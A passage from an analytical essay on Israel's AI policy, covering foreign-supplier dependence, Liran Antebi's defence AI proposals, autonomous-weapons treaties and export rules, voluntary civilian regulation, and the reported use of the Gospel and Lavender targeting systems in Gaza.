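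In November 2026 Askal warned more broadly that countries without a plan would lose large parts of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years, as AI came to run electricity, water and health care. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reports that he wants to work with the leading foreign companies while keeping control of the AI in critical infrastructure. His timing is a guess, and his agency would gain from a larger budget, but the danger he describes is real.

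*The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (Lorber, 2026) describes how the American company Anthropic refused to remove all restrictions on military use of its Claude model. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". If the US military can have this trouble with a domestic supplier, Israel should expect less influence over the same companies.

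But the Pentagon also has a secure platform that makes AI models available on classified networks. Secrecy is therefore a weaker reason to avoid outside suppliers than it was when Antebi wrote. Lorber concludes that Israel should cooperate more closely with the United States. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, urges the American side to do the same in *Israel's New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S.* (2026).

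Israel would still depend on the United States if it owned the computers. The processors in Askal's plan come from Nvidia, an American company. Israeli ministries have already had to deal with American quotas on AI chips, and the authority wants top-tier status for Israel under new US export rules. Even a computer in Israel may not be under Israeli control. In Project Spire, American and Israeli officials have discussed a secure research and computing site in the Negev, on land Israel would lease to the United States.

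The sensible course is for Israel to own what it could not safely lose, such as the models that run water and electricity systems or process secret intelligence, and to rent the rest. Askal's call for a balance is compatible with this. But his list of targets also includes a "sovereign foundation model", and the cost could differ by billions of dollars depending on whether he means building one from scratch or adapting an open one.

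### What to specialise in

Antebi warns against concentrating research on "niche applications", but also wants Israel to decide which fields are too big for it. These recommendations are compatible if "niche" means a narrow product that is soon out of date. She doesn't define the word, but contrasts it with research that brings a lasting advantage and reduces major risks.

In its April 2026 draft, the Israel Innovation Authority proposes that Israel lead in fields "where excellence outweighs scale", arguing that the country cannot win by imitating the United States or China. The authority would focus on AI applications, on chips and software for the AI industry, and on "physical AI", meaning systems such as robots that act in the physical world. It also wants Israel to have a central place in Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supplies. Its targets for the next five years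 include more than ten AI companies worth over $1 billion each and ten new chip-design start-ups. These are proposals for a strategy the authority is preparing with the directorate, according to its *Launching a request for comments from parties in the tech ecosystem*.

Antebi and the authority agree about physical AI, which fits her proposal to add AI to Israeli drones. Askal similarly said in June 2026 that Israel's advantage lay in making things like aircraft and drip irrigation "smarter".

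The authority's targets are mostly commercial, while Antebi starts from national security, so they would choose by different criteria. Hebrew software for intelligence work won't produce many billion-dollar companies, and methods of disrupting an enemy's AI have few private buyers, but the security agencies need both. A defence research plan based on the authority's criteria would probably leave them out.

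The authority also assumes that foundation models, the general models that companies build products on, are becoming a cheap, standard input. Prices have fallen steeply, but the best models have kept improving quickly since the draft came out. Israeli companies that build on foundation models will need reliable access to the newest ones, so the strategy depends on the alliance with the United States as much as on Israeli excellence.

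The authority rules out a race to build the largest models but keeps cyber security, finance, health, business software, defence, chips and robotics on its list. The government's 2026 plan adds a quantum computer. This is a long list for a country short of researchers, and the state has so far named very few fields it would leave to others.

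## Ethics, standards and human control

Antebi wants Israel to set up organisations to write AI standards and supervise AI safety. Her proposed code of ethics for defence AI would deal particularly with human-machine teams. The state would decide which systems remain under human supervision. Until AI is reliably safe and the legal questions are settled, researchers would prioritise AI that helps people over AI that replaces them.

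### Unreliable AI, with or without a weapon

In a late 2022 interview with CTech, Antebi argued that people should fear AI that does not work properly, whether or not the machine it controls carries a weapon. People judge an armed drone harshly because of its weapon, but a self-driving car can also kill people if its AI fails. She would make sure that the AI works before anyone uses either machine.

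In her memorandum, Antebi explains why this is difficult in defence. Agencies collect most of their data in quiet periods, and a system trained on that data may fail in a war. Engineers often cannot explain why a system made a particular decision. The systems also keep changing, so inspectors have to check them again. When rival systems meet on a battlefield, the result may surprise both armies, because each trained its system on different data.

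Antebi is inconsistent about how safe AI must be. In the interview she said it had to be "fine and perfect", which no system will be. The memorandum has a more usable rule. If a machine makes fewer errors than people do, it is better to rely on it, even if its decisions cannot be explained, unless society has decided on moral or legal grounds to leave the decision to a person. Applying this rule requires someone to measure both error rates in realistic conditions, which is a good argument for her standards bodies.

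She also thinks elected legislators in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, should settle the hard ethical questions by passing laws. "Who will decide for me, Tesla engineers?" she asked CTech. But she admitted that Knesset members do not know how to deal with such technical questions. Her 41 recommendations don't solve this problem. They include AI training for commanders but no technical staff for the Knesset.

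Antebi intends civilian bodies to adopt the safety norms that the security establishment develops. Some would transfer easily, such as retesting a system after each update, which makes as much sense in a hospital as in an air force. Others would not, because the laws of war permit some harm to bystanders that no health regulator would accept. Her plan also works only if the army publishes the norms so that civilian bodies can read them.

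### Autonomous weapons, treaties and exports

Antebi describes several legal difficulties with autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, which even people sometimes fail to do. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the target, and the law sets no number for this that a programmer could code. If a weapon kills unlawfully and no person made the decision, it is unclear whom to prosecute.

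Antebi still opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. In *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Antebi (2018) argued that Israel had no incentive to support one. Israel faces serious threats and exports unmanned weapons that a broad ban could cover, including the Harpy and Harop, which can circle over an area, find an enemy radar and dive into it without further instructions. Iran had not signed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states have discussed the subject since 2014, so a ban might bind Israel but not its main enemy. The United States and Russia also opposed new restrictions, and Antebi doubted that an agreement could work without them. In *The Proliferation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Antebi (2019) predicted that such weapons would become the mainstay of combat within about two decades.

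As an alternative, Antebi proposed that Israel consider adopting its own public rules, as the Pentagon had done. The rules would set clear limits for manufacturers and commanders and show other countries that Israel took the risks seriously. Israel would keep the right to cancel them if international events required it.

A rule that the government can drop when it becomes inconvenient gives weak protection, but a public rule is better than a secret one because other countries would notice if Israel dropped it. The American model is also looser than Antebi suggests. She describes it as an instruction not to buy or use weapons without a human in the operating loop, but the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. The directive is also an order within a ministry, which fits poorly with her later view that the Knesset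 should decide.

In the memorandum, Antebi left the treaty question more open and asked Israel to examine which uses of AI, if any, it should try to limit and which it should try to keep unrestricted. Israel's diplomacy has stayed close to her 2018 position. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, Israel defended the CCW talks and warned that separate initiatives could fragment the discussion. The CCW talks work by consensus, which gives every member a veto, so a state that prefers no new treaty has good reason to keep the discussion there.

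Antebi still favours more autonomy. According to ynet's *Bots over boots*, she told a conference in February 2026 that ground forces needed more autonomous and intuitive systems, mainly to reduce the risk to human life. She added that current machines still assisted people and did not fully replace them. These remarks also concern the market in which Shifters AI operates. The philosopher Asa Kasher, who advises the army on ethics, was more doubtful. He argued that full autonomy is not achievable because even people struggle to tell fighters from civilians in places like Gaza, and that the commander must make the final decision.

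Antebi wants export licensing rules that keep the industry strong but block sales that could harm Israel's security. She reports that some companies avoid defence work because officials might then classify their products as military and make them hard to sell abroad. Clearer rules could therefore bring more civilian firms into defence.

Her test does not cover harm that a buyer might do to other people. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in *Compliance by Design V* (2026), examined the Harop and two other Israeli weapons that loiter before attacking. In all three, an operator supervises the attack and can call it off, but Mako found no fixed, auditable limits in the public descriptions of the software. Lawful use then depends on the operator's training and on a radio link that an enemy may jam, and a foreign buyer may train its operators less well. Sales material may leave out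 safeguards that the makers keep secret. An export licence could still require proof of training, which would address Mako's concern without banning the sale.

### Israel's voluntary civilian principles

In *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology preferred to regulate private companies sector by sector rather than through one broad AI law. The regulator of each field, such as banking or medical devices, decides whether existing law is enough, fits any new rule to the risk, and where possible starts with voluntary standards or supervised trials.

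The ministry also recommended ethical principles adapted from those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The principles cover topics such as discrimination, transparency and safety, but they do not bind regulators or companies, and the ministry did not want anyone to use them to interpret the law. Its position on human oversight is close to Antebi's. Errors can go unnoticed without a person in the process, but requiring one everywhere would remove much of the benefit of automation. The ministry left regulators to decide when to require one.

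It also proposed a coordination centre to advise regulators, with a steering committee drawn from seven civilian bodies but not the Defence Ministry. Antebi had expected norms to spread from defence to civilian life, but Israel wrote its civilian principles first, and they did not cover defence.

The policy's legal status is weak. The State Comptroller of Israel found in 2024 that the government as a whole had never approved its principles, though *Proactive caution*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the policy Israel's official AI policy because the innovation minister endorsed it in December 2023.

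Israel has since adopted some binding rules that affect AI, but no general AI law. An amendment to the Privacy Protection Law gave regulators unprecedented enforcement powers in 2025, according to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande. The amendment matters to any company that trains AI on personal data, but does little to make AI systems reliable. In June 2026 a Knesset committee began debating a duty to label deepfakes in election campaigns, the news site Kikar HaShabat reported. Israel also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024, but signing a treaty does not by itself oblige a state to carry it out, and this one excludes national defence.

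### Sector regulators or a central safety body

Supporters of light rules can point out that contract, consumer, privacy and liability law already cover many of the harms AI might cause. A health regulator knows far more about a faulty diagnosis than a general AI office would. Israel sells most of its technology abroad, so unusual local rules would burden its companies while protecting few people. A mistake would be costly because high-tech produces 18% of Israel's GDP, according to IAPP.

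The case for a central body has become stronger as companies build more products on the same few general models. A bank, a school and a clinic may all use one model, and if it fails in the same way at all three, their separate regulators may treat the failures as unrelated. Each regulator also has to hire people who understand AI, and Israel is short of them. Antebi's view that the danger lies in the AI itself also supports a central body, although she asks for "organizations" rather than a single one and does not say what powers they should have. The Comptroller warned that a lack of regulation creates risks, and told the ministries to weigh a law like the European Union's against rules for each sector.

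Dividing the work between a small central team and sector regulators looks better than either extreme. The team could test widely used models and investigate serious failures, while the regulators could decide where companies may use those models. The team would need the legal power to demand information from companies, which a purely advisory centre lacks.

So far Israel has built the advisory part. The Innovation Ministry has a Center for AI Policy and Regulation, and the University of Haifa reports that a forum of 40 experts works under it. The National AI Directorate also coordinates regulation, according to BABL AI's *Erez Askal Named to Lead Israel's New National AI Directorate* (2025). Neither the Center nor the Directorate has any publicly known power to make a company test or withdraw a system. Israel National News's list of the main provisions of the 2026 national plan includes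 work against deepfakes and a mechanism for dealing with labour-market changes, but no safety supervisor or code of ethics.

### Published and unpublished defence rules

Israel's clearest recent public statement on military AI is its 2025 submission to the United Nations. Israel wrote that military AI must comply with existing international law and operate within a responsible chain of human command. It said that states should carry out legal reviews and that senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons. It also asked other states not to stigmatise the technology, arguing that it may help armies obey the law. Israel had recently endorsed a non-binding American-led declaration with similar principles.

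These principles overlap with Antebi's proposals but are much less specific. Israel presented them as what states should do and did not say which Israeli official carries them out or which of its systems need human approval.

No code of ethics for Israeli defence AI appears to be public, and no public document names a body that supervises its safety. Either could exist in secret. The army has a general code of ethics, and Mako notes that Israel reviews the legality of new weapons although it has not joined the treaty that requires this. Officers who run AI systems probably also have written instructions. A secret code can guide those officers, but it cannot show other countries that Israel limits itself, which is what Antebi wanted public rules to do in 2018.

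The civilian gap is more certain, because a regulator with powers over private companies would have to operate under a published law.

### The targeting systems in Gaza

The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 shows how hard it is to check such rules from outside. The army has used a system called the Gospel, which combines intelligence from several sources and suggests targets for attack. Another system, Lavender, processes information about people. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, describe Israel as unusually willing to discuss its use of such tools. But the army has been much less open about how well they work than about having them.

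In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about one in ten of these identifications was wrong. They said they often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army replied that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own directives.

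The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described its rules while the officers described what they did. The officers' testimony is more credible for being detailed and damaging to their own side, but they were anonymous and may not have known how other units worked. The army has not published figures that could resolve the disagreement, such as how long analysts spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

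If the officers are right, the case also exposes a weakness in Antebi's preference for AI that assists people. Both systems assist people, at least formally, because an officer makes the decision. A rule that only requires a person's approval would therefore allow what the critics object to. To prevent that, the rule would have to guarantee the officer enough time and evidence to say no. Antebi worried in 2020 that senior officers trusted AI too little, but the officers who spoke to +972 described excessive trust in it.

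A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover these systems either. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that the CCW talks have focused on weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention, although some participants argue that software that advises on targets raises similar concerns.

Outsiders could check some of Antebi's proposals without seeing any secrets, but usually only the written rule and not whether anyone follows it:

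| Proposal | What the public could check | What requires secret records |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | The text, if the army publishes it | Whether units obey it |
| Safety supervisor | Its powers, budget and independence | Its findings on particular systems |
| Human supervision | Which types of system need approval | How carefully officers review each case |
| AI that assists people first | The stated policy | Whether officers can really overrule the machine |
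| Export rules | The licensing criteria | Most individual decisions |

Inspectors can check the secret records only if those records exist. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) points out that outsiders do not know exactly what data the Gospel uses, and that without reliable logs even commanders cannot work out why a strike went wrong. She proposes that every AI recommendation include the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence.

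An inspector with security clearance could then examine a sample. The State Comptroller already audits the Defence Ministry and could do this work with technical help. The Comptroller could publish how often officers rejected the software's suggestions and how long they took to decide, without identifying any targets.
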